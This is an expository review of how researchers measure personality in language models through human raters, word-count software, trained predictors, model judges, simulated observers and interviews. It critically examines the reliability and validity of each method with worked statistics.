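About 20 people judged each dialogue. To measure how stable their combined judgment was, Cho and colleagues split the raters into two halves, correlated the results and corrected for the smaller size of each half. This split-half reliability was .90, mostly because the group was large. By the averaging formula, 20 raters reach .90 together if each has a reliability of about .31, which is no better than that of a typical single judge of personality. Five such raters would reach only .69. The reliability figure does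 not show how well the results would generalize to other characters, because the readers saw only ten pairs of personalities, each in five versions.

Readers recognized traits almost equally well with two of the methods (78.7% and 78.5%), even though they rated one far more natural than the other (67.8 against 20.2 out of 100). The less natural method, steering, changes the numbers inside the model while it writes.

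Other tests with more extreme characters have produced higher scores. In *Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2025), people played a game of trust against five GPT-4o agents, each with one dominant trait. Three personality psychologists read a third of the dialogues and rated the agents on a 44-item questionnaire, without knowing which trait each agent had been assigned. They gave the assigned traits average scores between 4.53 and 4.80 out of 5.

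The results omit the psychologists' ratings of the agents' other traits, so readers cannot check discriminant validity. Before the games, the agreeable agent rated itself 5.00 for agreeableness but also 4.50 for conscientiousness. If the psychologists had the same impression, they recognized a pleasant and reliable character rather than agreeableness in particular. None of the five agents was assigned a low level of a trait, so the published scores cannot show whether the psychologists would have recognized one.

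In *PsychAdapter* (2024), experts sorted generated texts into low, neutral and high levels of a trait or of a mental health measure. They were right 87.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% by guessing. When Cho and colleagues rebuilt the method on Llama-3-8B and tested it with their random pairs, readers were right 71.2% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable because the underlying models differed, but the trait levels tested and the form of the question probably account for part of the gap.

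Scoring a default character is harder than any of these tasks. Suppose random error in each score has a standard deviation of one point on the five-point scale. A reader comparing an extravert whose text should score 4.5 with an introvert whose text should score 1.5 will identify the extravert about 98% of the time. If two default characters should score 3.8 and 3.5, the same reader will identify the more extraverted one only about 58% of the time. A reader who sees only one of them has no comparison, and the reader's leniency alone could easily shift the score by more than the 0.3-point difference between the two.

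Jayakumar, Dash and Mukherjee (2025), in *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness*, saw a similar problem with a model judge. They instructed one GPT-4o mini agent to be introverted and another to be extraverted while explaining the poem "Dover Beach". The extraverted agent wrote longer answers and used emojis. Google's Gemini, which labelled the answers one at a time, still called most of each agent's answers introverted, usually because they contained detailed explanations, which any expert on a poem would give whatever their personality. Comparing the two agents' answers side by side would have kept the features they shared from affecting the judgment.

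Comparisons give only a relative order. A reader can say which of two chatbots is more talkative, but this doesn't show whether either is talkative by any other standard. To place 25 models on one scale, researchers need to compare many pairs or use a common reference text.

### Playing a part

Even perfect accuracy in these experiments would not show that a model has the trait. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats its ratings as estimates of the personality perceived in an agent's words, not of the agent's "true" personality. A trait has to recur across occasions, but the same GPT-4 wrote as all 32 characters and switched between introvert and extravert characters when one word in the prompt changed. The readers were recognizing GPT-4's ability to portray a type of person.

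Stories add a further complication because a narrator's conduct is not the model's. One unconscientious narrator organizes a company retreat with no schedule or planned activities, but GPT-4 did not have to write carelessly to tell that story. Evidence that GPT-4 itself is careless would be something like skipped instructions or unchecked mistakes that recur across many tasks without being prompted. By that standard, the 102 stories that named a trait despite instructions not to are more relevant to GPT-4's own habits than the 32 that the readers judged.

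## Counting words as evidence of personality

Software that counts the words in a story returns the same numbers every time, while two readers can score the story differently. Psychologists most often use a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). Tausczik and Pennebaker (2010), in *The Psychological Meaning of Words*, describe it as a transparent program that counts words in psychologically meaningful categories, such as emotions or social relationships. To measure personality with these counts, researchers first have to show that people with a certain trait use certain words, and then that the same link holds for models.

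### From a sentence to a percentage

Each LIWC category is a list of words. The program counts how many words of a text are on the list and divides by the total number of words. Take an invented sentence of 20 words, in which each word is worth 5%:

*I worry about the roof, but we love our new house and our friend said she would help us move.*

| Category | Words that match | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|
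| Affiliation | we, our, our, help, us | 25% |
| Positive tone | love, new | 10% |
| Social behavior | said, love | 10% |
| Anxiety | worry | 5% |
| Curiosity | none | 0% |

The table uses only the sample words that Jiang and colleagues print for each category, and the real lists are much longer. A word can count towards several categories, as "love" does here. The program counts words regardless of what the sentence means, so "I never worry" would also raise the anxiety score. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), which applies LIWC to the dialogues of AI agents, calls the method "context-free" for a similar reason.

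To link a word category to a trait, researchers need texts by many authors whose trait scores they know. They take two numbers for each author, such as a neuroticism score and a percentage of anxiety words, and correlate them across authors. If the trait has only two levels, they code low as 0 and high as 1 and use the same formula, which gives a point-biserial correlation.

Testing many word categories produces false positives. Jiang and colleagues tested 405 correlations between 81 categories and five traits. At the usual 5% threshold, about 20 of them would look significant even if no category were related to personality.

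### What words reveal about people

Pennebaker and King (1999), in *Linguistic styles*, established word counting as a method for studying personality. They first tested reliability on diaries by 15 people in treatment for substance abuse, writing assignments by 35 students and journal abstracts by 40 social psychologists, and found good internal consistency for more than 36 kinds of word use. They then compared the writing of more than 1,200 students with the students' answers to a Big Five questionnaire, and found effects they called modest. For example, more neurotic students used more words for negative emotions.

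Later research has confirmed that word counts correlate only weakly with self-reported personality traits. *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (Koutsoumpis et al., 2022) pooled 31 samples with 85,724 people. For each trait, the strongest correlation with a LIWC word category was between .08 and .14. A correlation of .14 means that the category accounts for about 2% of the differences between people in that trait. All 52 categories together explained 5.1% of the variation in self-reported traits.

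Word counts explained 38.5% of the variation in observer-reported traits, with the strongest single correlations ranging from .18 to .39. Word counts therefore track observers' impressions of a person much better than they track the person's self-ratings. If some observers had read the same texts that the software counted, that overlap would explain part of the difference. Only 20 of the 260 possible links between a word category and a trait held for both self-reports and observer ratings.

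### Stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Jiang and colleagues ran LIWC on all 640 stories written by their GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 personas, including stories that named a trait. They correlated the use of each word category with the personas' assigned traits, then did the same for 2,467 essays people wrote between 1997 and 2004, using the writers' self-reported traits. The table shows how many of the categories that correlated with a trait in the people's essays also correlated with it in the models' stories.

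| Trait | Markers in people's essays | Shared by GPT-3.5 | Shared by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 18 | 16 | 10 |
| Agreeableness | 23 | 16 | 13 |
| Conscientiousness | 31 | 1 | 11 |
| Neuroticism | 27 | 7 | 15 |
| Openness | 36 | 2 | 17 |

Across the five traits, GPT-4 shared 66 of the 135 human markers and GPT-3.5 shared 42. Jiang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 writes more like people do, which holds for the total but not for extraversion or agreeableness. GPT-3.5 also separated its personas most clearly on those two traits in the questionnaire. Its extraverts and introverts scored 7.8 standard deviations apart, while its conscientious and unconscientious personas scored only 1.6 apart. Both the word counts and the questionnaire thus suggest that GPT-3.5 portrayed some traits far more distinctly than others.

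The number of shared markers is hard to interpret by itself. If assigning a trait changed half of the 81 categories at random, about half of the human markers would be among them by chance. Jiang and colleagues do not report how many categories changed in the models' stories in total, which is needed to judge the overlap. The samples also differ in size. A correlation of about .04 is significant with 2,467 essays, but with 320 stories it must be about .11, so a model could reproduce a typical human marker as strongly as it appears in the essays without reaching significance.

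Many of the models' markers were far stronger than people's. Jiang and colleagues also correlated the word categories with the personas' questionnaire scores. For GPT-4, openness correlated .55 with words for curiosity, and agreeableness correlated −.51 with words for conflict. Both correlations are more than three times as strong as the strongest one Koutsoumpis and colleagues found for people's self-reports. The design explains some of the difference, because every persona was either high or low on every trait, whereas most people fall in between.

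Stereotyping may explain some of it too. In personality theory, striving for achievement is part of conscientiousness, and personas assigned high conscientiousness used more achievement words, such as "work" and "better". In the human essays, these words had no significant relation to conscientiousness. The models seem to have written what people expect a conscientious person to write. Jiang and colleagues suspect that a model displays an assigned trait strongly, while real people are more varied. GPT-3.5 did not follow the stereotype consistently, since its neurotic personas used fewer words for sadness than its stable ones, whereas neurotic people and GPT-4's neurotic personas used more.

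However, the models wrote personal stories, while the people wrote down whatever passed through their minds. A model writing a story can give a conscientious narrator a demanding job, and then use words about work and success because the plot involves them. Students recording their thoughts may all mention classes and exams, whether or not they are conscientious. Jiang and colleagues warn against treating the human essays as an absolute standard.

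The markers also differed between models. Agreeable GPT-4 personas used more words for helping and caring (.29), but agreeable Llama 2 personas used slightly fewer (−.22). Llama 2 personas high in openness used fewer achievement words (−.42). A list of markers made for one model may therefore not work for another. All three models date from 2023 or earlier.

### A predictor trained on people's posts

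A researcher does not have to decide in advance which words belong together. Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*, collected the Facebook posts and Big Five questionnaires of 66,732 people and had a computer learn which language went with which scores. In its simplest form, a predictor of this kind is a weighted sum:

predicted trait = constant + (weight of word 1 × its frequency) + (weight of word 2 × its frequency) + …

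Training fits the weights that best reproduce the questionnaire scores. The trained predictor can score text written by someone who has never filled in a questionnaire or by a language model.

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues scored models' writing this way in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The researchers had mostly validated questionnaires against other questionnaires, so they needed a different kind of measure.

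Researchers wrote 2,250 profiles by combining five traits, nine levels of each trait and 50 short biographies. Each profile set the level of one trait, using adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely", and added details such as a love of gardening. Under every profile, four models answered a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, one item at a time, and wrote Facebook status updates about work, family, friends and other set topics. Flan-PaLM 540B was meant to write 100 updates per profile, and the other models 500 each. A research tool called Apply Magic Sauce, trained on people's status updates, then estimated personality from the posts.

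Questionnaire scores and text scores correlated .67 on average across the models, compared with .38 in earlier research on people. The next table gives the rank correlation between the text scores and the assigned levels.

| Assigned trait | Flan-PaLM 540B | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .76 | .85 | .84 | .83 |
| Agreeableness | .77 | .79 | .84 | .89 |
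| Conscientiousness | .68 | .72 | .77 | .81 |
| Neuroticism | .72 | .77 | .77 | .74 |
| Openness | .47 | .76 | .84 | .82 |

Serapio-García and colleagues conclude that a model's questionnaire answers capture latent traits that also appear in its behavior. A simpler explanation is that both measures follow the prompt. GPT-4o's questionnaire scores correlated about .97 with the assigned levels, and its text scores about .82. If the two had nothing in common except the prompt, they should still correlate

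.97 × .82 ≈ .80

The same calculation for the other three models gives values between .65 and .74. The observed average of .67 is no higher than we would expect from the prompt alone. This comparison is rough because the .67 covers all 2,250 profiles, and each trait was set in only 450 of them. The comparison with people is also uneven because the profiles ranged from one extreme of a trait to the other. Every post came from an assigned persona, so the correlations are not evidence about the models' default characters.

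The posts may also have echoed the prompt's vocabulary. Serapio-García and colleagues chose status updates partly because they expected models to reuse fewer of the prompt's adjectives in them. Yet Flan-PaLM characters with very low openness expressed conservative political views. The researchers suggest this may reflect bias in the training data, but their sample prompt for that level describes the character as "extremely socially conservative", so the model may only have been following instructions. In a different experiment, *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) traced 16% of the linguistic patterns in generated texts to the prompts.

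Chatbots' self-reports agreed less with users' ratings in Zou and colleagues' study, but those chatbots were planning trips and teaching, whereas a status update prompts people to talk about themselves. The predictor also had hundreds of posts for most profiles, while each user in the chatbot study had a single conversation to judge from.

### Whether human markers apply to models

When a model speaks as its default character, researchers have no assigned trait level to compare word counts with, so they must assume that a marker means the same thing in a model as in a person. That assumption may be wrong. People who swear more tend to be less agreeable and less conscientious, but a chatbot may avoid swearing because its developer trained it to. A predictor would then rate it, and every other chatbot trained the same way, as more agreeable and conscientious. *Experiences Build Characters*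 (2026) proposes that technical documents full of commands lead a model to write assertively, and that personality classifiers mistake this for extraversion. Word lists designed for models need checking too, since a count of refusal words that Contreras tried failed validation.

In *Secret Keepers*, Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Gemini rewrite text by people whose traits were known, to see what the models did to human markers of those traits. For personality, they used 2,348 student essays from the same collection that Jiang and colleagues used. They asked each model either to rephrase a text or to correct its syntax and grammar, without mentioning the writer's traits. To limit false alarms, they divided the usual .05 threshold by the number of tests, which for five traits and 24 categories gives .05 ÷ 120, or about .0004. Rewriting removed some links between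 words and traits but left others, and overall it made the writers' traits only slightly harder to predict.

The same group extended the work with Llama 3 in place of Llama 2. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, list what happened to individual markers, including these:

| Trait | Still significant after rewriting | No longer significant |
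|---|---|---|
| Openness | "I", swearing | Long words |
| Conscientiousness | Anger, swearing | Negative emotion |
| Extraversion | Social words, positive emotion | Negative emotion, pronouns |
| Agreeableness | Positive emotion, swearing | Negative emotion, disgust |

The right-hand column overstates some of the losses, because the original correlations are so weak that a tiny change can make one nonsignificant. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns, for example, fell only from .064 to .055 but was no longer significant. The correlation between neuroticism and negative emotion words was stronger to begin with and barely changed (.190 before and .199 after).

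The 2025 study also trained classifiers on the original essays to label authors high or low on each trait, then applied them to the rewritten versions. The classifiers' average score on a standard accuracy measure, where 1 is perfect, fell from .658 to .602; guessing would have scored .514. The classifiers were not very good even on the original essays, and rewriting removed over a third of their advantage over chance.

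The classifiers' mistakes were systematic. Compared with the writers' own questionnaire results, the rewritten essays were rated as more open and more agreeable, by 0.21 and 0.27 standard deviations, and less extraverted, by 0.52. The models had largely preserved the meaning of the essays, so most of the shift must come from the wording. A sociable student who had a model tidy up an essay would therefore score as more reserved.

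Text that a model writes from scratch probably carries a similar shift. If a predictor trained on people rates a chatbot as introverted, the score may reflect a feature of polished prose in general. Comparing several models on the same task cancels out a shift they all share, just as it cancels out a reader's leniency. But if the models also write alike, there are fewer differences to compare. In the same study, rewriting reduced the variation in writing complexity between texts by 21 to 50% where the change was significant.

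### Topic, length and formatting

Even a comparison between models can mislead if their texts differ in more than personality, most obviously in topic. In the published example of an agreeable narrator written by GPT-4, the narrator is an event coordinator who plans a company gala and triple-checks the caterers. That story is bound to contain many words about work, however agreeable the narrator is. Serapio-García and colleagues reduced this problem by giving every character the same list of topics, although each could also write about other things.

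Word percentages are less reliable in short texts. One extra anxiety word adds five percentage points to the score of a 20-word reply but only about 0.1 to that of an 800-word story. Koutsoumpis and colleagues found that links between words and traits were mostly stronger in longer texts. Requiring everyone to write the same amount only partly solves the problem. As *LEX-EC* (2026) points out, a text's length is related to its style and purpose, so their effects are hard to separate.

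Chatbots often answer in headings and bulleted lists, which were rare in the student essays. Lists tend to leave out pronouns and connecting words, which changes the percentages of all other kinds of words. They can also distort measures based on sentences. GPT-4's more open personas wrote longer sentences (.26), but a program that looks for full stops could count a whole list without them as one very long sentence, leading researchers to mistake the layout for openness. Researchers could ask every model for plain prose, though a habit of answering in lists may be part of the default character they want to measure.

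## Language models that talk to another model and then rate it

Many researchers use a language model as a judge because it reads whole sentences in context, unlike word-counting software, and can rate thousands of texts for less than a panel of readers would cost. Most of these judges rate text already collected, but Huang and Hadfi had theirs talk to the model before rating it, as an acquaintance would.

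### What a judge receives and returns

A judge is an ordinary language model prompted with a trait definition, a text to rate, a scale and an answer format. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used one template for 240 traits, including "calm" and "sarcastic".

| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Trait | Its name and a description, with an instruction to consider only this trait |
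| Text | One question and the model's answer, with labels showing where each begins and ends |
| Scale | From 0 ("trait not present at all") to 100 ("trait strongly present") |
| Output | A number and nothing else, or the word REFUSAL if the model clearly refused to answer |

A language model also wrote a description of each trait and 40 questions likely to bring the trait out. For example, a question about people who take credit for others' work should separate a diplomatic model from an acerbic one. The template doesn't define scores such as 40 or 60, so the judge has to set its own standard, as a human reader does with a five-point scale. Lu and colleagues, however, described every level of the 0-to-3 scale they used to rate how fully a model was playing a role such as "programmer".

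Some researchers extract a finer score than the number the judge writes. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. If a judge gives 80 a probability of .5, 70 a probability of .3 and 50 a probability of .2, its expected score is

(.5 × 80) + (.3 × 70) + (.2 × 50) = 71

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) computed scores this way in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. They still consider such scores unreliable for fine distinctions, and kept only responses that scored above 70 or below 30.

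### A hundred characters and their acquaintances

In Huang and Hadfi's main experiment, GPT-4o played both the subjects and their observers. Huang and Hadfi created 100 subjects, each with a name, an age, a gender and adjectives describing its assigned level of each Big Five trait. Each subject had 15 observers: five friends, five relatives and five coworkers. The observers also had names, ages and genders, but no assigned personality.

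GPT-4o then wrote five everyday scenarios for each pair, following instructions to create situations that would reveal the subject's personality without assuming what it was. In one, Ryan drops in on Beverly and offers to mow her overgrown lawn. The observer always spoke first, and the two talked until both considered the conversation over. The full design has 7,500 conversations and costs about $2.90 per subject.

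Afterwards, each observer received the transcripts of its five conversations and rated the subject on the 50 questionnaire items. The subject rated itself on the same items. Huang and Hadfi averaged the 15 observers' scores and compared the averages with the assigned levels and with ratings by people, who had each read five of the dialogues. They used rank correlations, which compare only the order of the scores.

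| Trait | Self-report and assigned level | Observers and assigned level | Self-report and human readers | Observers and human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .97 | .55 | −.25 | .48 |
| Conscientiousness | .95 | .85 | .47 | .43 |
| Extraversion | .95 | .84 | .79 | .76 |
| Agreeableness | .94 | .84 | .63 | .85 |
| Neuroticism | .93 | .86 | .22 | .42 |

Huang and Hadfi conclude that the self-reports echo the personality adjectives in the prompt, while the observers' ratings reflect how the subject behaved.

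### What each rater had to go on

The design nearly guarantees the first half of that conclusion, because the self-report prompt contained the adjectives but none of the dialogues, while the observers were given the dialogues without the adjectives. A fairer comparison would also include the subject's own dialogues in its self-report prompt.

In one published case, Ethan had the lowest possible level of agreeableness and rated himself 1.7 out of 5, but his observers gave him an average of 3.0. In the dialogue, his mentor Jacob asks how to divide a project's resources, and Ethan suggests splitting them evenly and apologizes for not being more help. He comes across as unadventurous and unsure of himself but hardly hostile, so the observers' score seems to describe him better.

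The evidence from human readers is much weaker, because Huang and Hadfi collected only 16 valid samples. With so few, a rank correlation has to reach about .50 to be statistically significant, and the observers' ratings correlated that strongly with the readers' only for extraversion and agreeableness. The correlation of .48 for openness is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to .80. The self-reports agreed with the readers slightly better than the observers did on conscientiousness and extraversion, but the differences are too small to support a conclusion.

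Huang and Hadfi repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. Across the three models and five traits, the observers agreed with human readers better than the self-reports did in 12 of 15 cases. The repeats are weaker evidence than they appear because all three models used the same 16 human samples. The observers' scores were also closer in value to the readers' scores. For GPT-4o, they differed by about 0.6 points on average, compared with 1.2 for the self-reports. Some of that advantage may come from observers avoiding the ends of the scale, since moderate scores are seldom very far from anyone else's.

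The observers' ratings averaged 0.91 points above the self-reports on agreeableness and 0.39 points above them on conscientiousness. Among people who know each other well, self-ratings and observer ratings differ only slightly on all five traits. Huang and Hadfi suspect that training models to please users distorts the models' self-reports. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o could not be as disagreeable as its prompt specified, and the observers rated its actual behavior.

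*PsyPlay* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2025) found this kind of failure in GPT-3.5. The model played pairs of characters with assigned traits who discussed everyday problems, and a GPT-3.5 judge then rated each character as high or low on each trait. The judge's rating matched the assigned trait for 94% of the agreeable characters but only 46% of the disagreeable ones. When Higgs-Llama-3, a model trained for role-play, played the same characters, the figure for disagreeable characters rose to 91%, so the judge could evidently recognize disagreeableness when a model displayed it.

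A model's behavior in a conversation also depends on its partner. In one of the *PsyPlay* dialogues, a character who first admits that he is prone to nerves is in good spirits after a few turns with a highly conscientious partner. The observers in the GPT-4o experiment probably had a similar effect, so each helped to produce the behavior it rated, as a user does when rating a chatbot. The observers had no personality of their own and talked like a courteous chatbot. Jacob, for example, thanks Ethan for his honesty and calls his perspective valuable.

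Models playing coworkers gave higher ratings for conscientiousness than those playing friends or relatives, and models playing relatives gave higher ratings for agreeableness than those playing coworkers. Huang and Hadfi see this as a sign that a model's personality depends on its surroundings, as a person's does. But both the scenarios and the role in the observer's prompt changed, and an observer told to play a relative may give warmer ratings because families are supposed to be fond of each other. Having one outside judge rate all the transcripts would show which explanation is right.

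### When judge and subject are the same model

GPT-4o rated characters that GPT-4o had played, which raises the possibility of favoritism. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, measured it in judgments of quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then scored all the answers for helpfulness, completeness and four other qualities. Three trained people scored every answer as well. In simplified form, the researchers' equation is

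judge's score = judge's usual level + (slope × human score) + bonus for its own answers + bonus for its relatives' answers

The human score is needed because a judge may rate its own answers higher when they are in fact better. After accounting for the human score, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still rated their own answers higher, while Llama 3 8B rated its own lower. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from the same company. The increases were small, around .02 on a scale where most average scores lay between .90 and 1, but they were comparable to the difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

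If the same thing happens with traits, it would hardly affect the table above, because a fixed bonus raises all 100 subjects' scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. It would distort a comparison of default characters more, since a GPT judge might rate GPT models a little warmer or more conscientious than Claude models only because it is a GPT model too.

Shared conventions are a bigger problem for the GPT-4o experiment. GPT-4o may recognize worry from stock phrases of its own that a person would overlook. The observers' ratings of neuroticism correlated .86 with the assigned levels but only .42 with the human readers' ratings. Shared conventions would produce this gap, but so would careless or inconsistent readers. The repeats with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 do not help distinguish these explanations, because they seem to have used the same model on both sides of the conversation.

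Other researchers have used different models as judge and subject. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) compared two judges, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-4.1 mini, on text by a third model, Qwen2.5-7B. As the researchers strengthened a trait in the text, both judges' scores rose in much the same way. However, both judges come from OpenAI and may share rating tendencies. *PERSONA* (2026) used judges from different companies. GPT-4.1 mini's ratings of 200 responses correlated .91 on average with the ratings of three experts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about equally well.

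### How much additional observers help

The formula for the reliability of an average, which psychologists call the Spearman-Brown formula, predicts what Huang and Hadfi should have gained by using several observers. Suppose a single observer has a reliability of .30, about what a single human judge of personality achieves. Five observers together then reach

(5 × .30) ÷ (1 + 4 × .30) = 1.5 ÷ 2.2 ≈ .68

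and seven reach 2.1 ÷ 2.8 = .75. An average's correlation with anything else, such as the assigned level, grows with the square root of its reliability. The last two columns show how that correlation should grow if it ends at .85 with all 15 observers, roughly the value for four of the five traits.

| Observers | Reliability of the average if one observer has .30 | Expected correlation with the assigned level | The same if one observer has .60 |
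|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | .68 | .75 | .82 |
| 7 | .75 | .79 | .83 |
| 15 | .87 | .85 | .85 |

Huang and Hadfi found that the correlations mostly stopped rising after five to seven observers. They recommend using that number, and compare it to the roughly five people in a typical person's innermost circle of friends. The comparison isn't needed to explain the plateau, because the formula gives diminishing returns for raters of any kind. The early plateau looks more like the last column than the column before it, so each GPT-4o observer was probably much more reliable than a typical human judge, which is unsurprising because all 15 were the same model.

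Averaging makes ratings more reliable by reducing the effect of each judge's own error, but it does not reduce a bias that all the judges share. Suppose a character's behavior merits a 3.0, all judges rate it half a point too high, and each judge's own error has a standard deviation of one point. The average of five judges will be about 3.5, give or take 0.45. With a hundred judges, the spread shrinks to 0.1, but the average is still about half a point too high. Huang and Hadfi write in their abstract that averaging reduces systematic bias, but in their analysis they correctly describe systematic bias as the part of the error that averaging cannot remove.

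A bias that all judges share can still distort comparisons between texts. If all judges wrongly score polite phrasing as conscientiousness, polite characters rank higher, and the judges' agreement makes the ratings look more reliable.

Using judges from different companies should help, but perhaps not much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. A hundred people had already labeled each of the 1,000 pairs, and their majority verdict counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The judges' errors had an average correlation of .391, which makes the number of effectively independent votes

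9 ÷ (1 + 8 × .391) ≈ 2.2

With a correlation of .391, adding similar judges cannot raise the effective number of independent judges above 1 ÷ .391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli found similar correlations when models chose the better of two answers, but did not test ratings of personality.

This formula has the same denominator as Spearman-Brown, but a high correlation between raters counts against the ratings instead of in their favor, because agreement is treated as shared error and not as evidence of the trait. The ratings alone can't show which interpretation is right. To check, Kohli had the verdicts of 100 people, and Huang and Hadfi had 16 readers.

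### Easy cases and hard ones

When researchers do check judges against people, agreement often looks high. In *PsyPlay*, three graduate students read dialogues and decided which traits a character showed, and the GPT-3.5 judge agreed with them on 499 of 567 labels, or 88%. Agreement was highest for agreeableness and neuroticism (93% each) and lowest for extraversion (79%).

Agreement percentages like these depend on how varied the characters are. Most of the agreeableness labels in that project were on the agreeable side, and GPT-3.5 often made even the disagreeable characters sound pleasant. If the judge and the students had each called 85% of the characters agreeable at random, they would still have agreed about 75% of the time. Comparing the actual 93% agreement with 75% is therefore a fairer measure of the judge's skill than comparing it with 50%.

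Other checks use only texts with very different scores. For *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), two people compared pairs of texts in which the judge had scored one below 20 and the other above 70 for "evil". One person agreed with the judge on 28 of 30 pairs and the other on 29. This shows that the judge can recognize evil to some degree, but not that a text it scores at 55 is more evil than one it scores at 45. The high correlation in *PERSONA* is also due at least partly to large differences between texts, because the researchers chose the 200 responses to cover the full range of each trait.

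Geng and colleagues set a harder task. Four people read each of 100 responses and chose between two opposite traits, such as joyful and miserable, or answered "hard to tell". Any two people agreed on 76% of the responses, and the judge agreed with them on 73%. By that standard the judge was almost as good as another person, but the standard is imperfect because people disagreed with each other on about a quarter of the responses.

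Those responses also came from a model acting out assigned traits. With default characters, where the differences are smaller, Contreras found that correlations between judges' and people's ratings of single responses ranged from .14 for deference to .60 for guardedness.

### Judging real people

Researchers can also test a judge on people, whose traits do not come from a prompt. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used interviews in which adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The 518 people in the analysis had filled in a ten-item Big Five questionnaire, and GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama 3.3 model and a DeepSeek model estimated these answers from the transcripts. The highest correlation for any item was .27, for "tends to be lazy", and agreement beyond chance was close to zero.

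One of the models gave nearly the same trait scores when it repeated the task three times, with intraclass correlations between .81 and 1.00, even though its ratings were mostly wrong. The models also put nearly 300 more people in the "high" group for agreeableness and conscientiousness than the questionnaires did. Those are the two traits on which the GPT-4o observers rated characters above their self-reports, so lenient rating may explain some of that gap after all.

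The transcripts contained more information than the judges had used. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) prompted the newer GPT-5 mini to judge the same interviews, and the results were still weak and inconsistent. They also trained GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the interviews and the matching questionnaire scores. For the remaining people, its estimates correlated up to .718 with conscientiousness and .631 with agreeableness. The sample combined firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, new college students and others, and a transcript usually reveals which group a person belongs to. If the groups differed in their average scores, the trained model may have learned those averages as well as signs of personality.

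Other studies are less discouraging. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites two in which GPT models' estimates of personality from people's writing correlated with self-reports at about .25 to .40. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026), Wright, Ringwald and colleagues had seven commercial models rate people's personalities from streams of thought and daily video diaries. The ratings matched self-reports at least as well as other people's ratings usually do, and they predicted daily behavior and mental health. The average of the seven models' ratings did best, which suggests that different models' errors in judging personality are less alike than those Kohli found when models judged sentences.

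A correlation of .30 is also close to what Connelly and Ones found for single human observers, many of whom had known the person they rated for years. How much the judges can infer seems to depend heavily on the text. Someone writing down whatever comes to mind may reveal more than someone answering set questions about a stressful event, and a chatbot's reply to a request for travel tips may reveal less than either.

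### Shared ideas about which traits go together

A judge that uses trait words as people do will also share people's assumptions about which traits go together. To find out how similar these assumptions are, Geng and colleagues used ratings from a website where 3.4 million volunteers had scored fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". They made a table of the correlations between 385 of these scales. They then had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, act out both ends of each scale and recorded how the numbers inside the model differed between the two. Comparing these differences across scales gave a second table of relations between traits. The two tables correlated at .77, or .71 after excluding pairs of scales with nearly the same meaning.

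This is good news for anyone who wants a judge to understand "stubborn" roughly as a person would, although the finding comes from one model's internal numbers and not from its ratings. It also means a judge may fill gaps in the evidence as people do. If cheerful characters are usually kind, a judge may give a cheerful chatbot a high score for kindness before it has done anything kind. Human readers may make the same mistake, and their agreement with the judge would then hide it.

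Geng and colleagues also tested whether the model's internal trait directions could describe characters from their quoted lines alone. For 256 characters, the profiles had a median correlation of .33 with the volunteers' ratings across all 385 scales. The profiles matched the ratings worst for characters who talk differently from how they act. Aladdin's clever talk made him look studious and disciplined, while the volunteers, who knew the story, considered him a spontaneous goof-off.

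## Personality interviews with role-playing characters

Aladdin's quoted lines contain only what the plot required, but an interviewer can ask about whatever reveals a trait. In a structured interview, a method from clinical psychology, the interviewer asks everyone the same questions, lets them answer freely, and scores the answers. The method falls between self-report and observer rating, because people describe themselves but do not score themselves. *INCHARACTER* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) used it on role-playing agents, which are models set up to talk as a particular character.

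### From questionnaire item to interview question

The 32 characters included Hermione Granger, Sheldon Cooper from *The Big Bang Theory*, and Zhong Li from the video game *Genshin Impact*. GPT-3.5 played them, using a description of each character and samples of dialogue. Wang and colleagues interviewed them with 14 questionnaires but concentrated on two, the Big Five Inventory and 16Personalities. 16Personalities is a popular online test that sorts people into types such as INTJ by placing them on one side or the other of four dimensions, including introversion versus extraversion.

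One Big Five item, "Values artistic, aesthetic experiences", counts towards openness. For the interview, a language model turned the item into the question "Do you value artistic, aesthetic experiences?" and a person checked the wording. In the published example, the character Zhong Li replies that art is everywhere in his homeland and lets people experience deeper emotions and thoughts.

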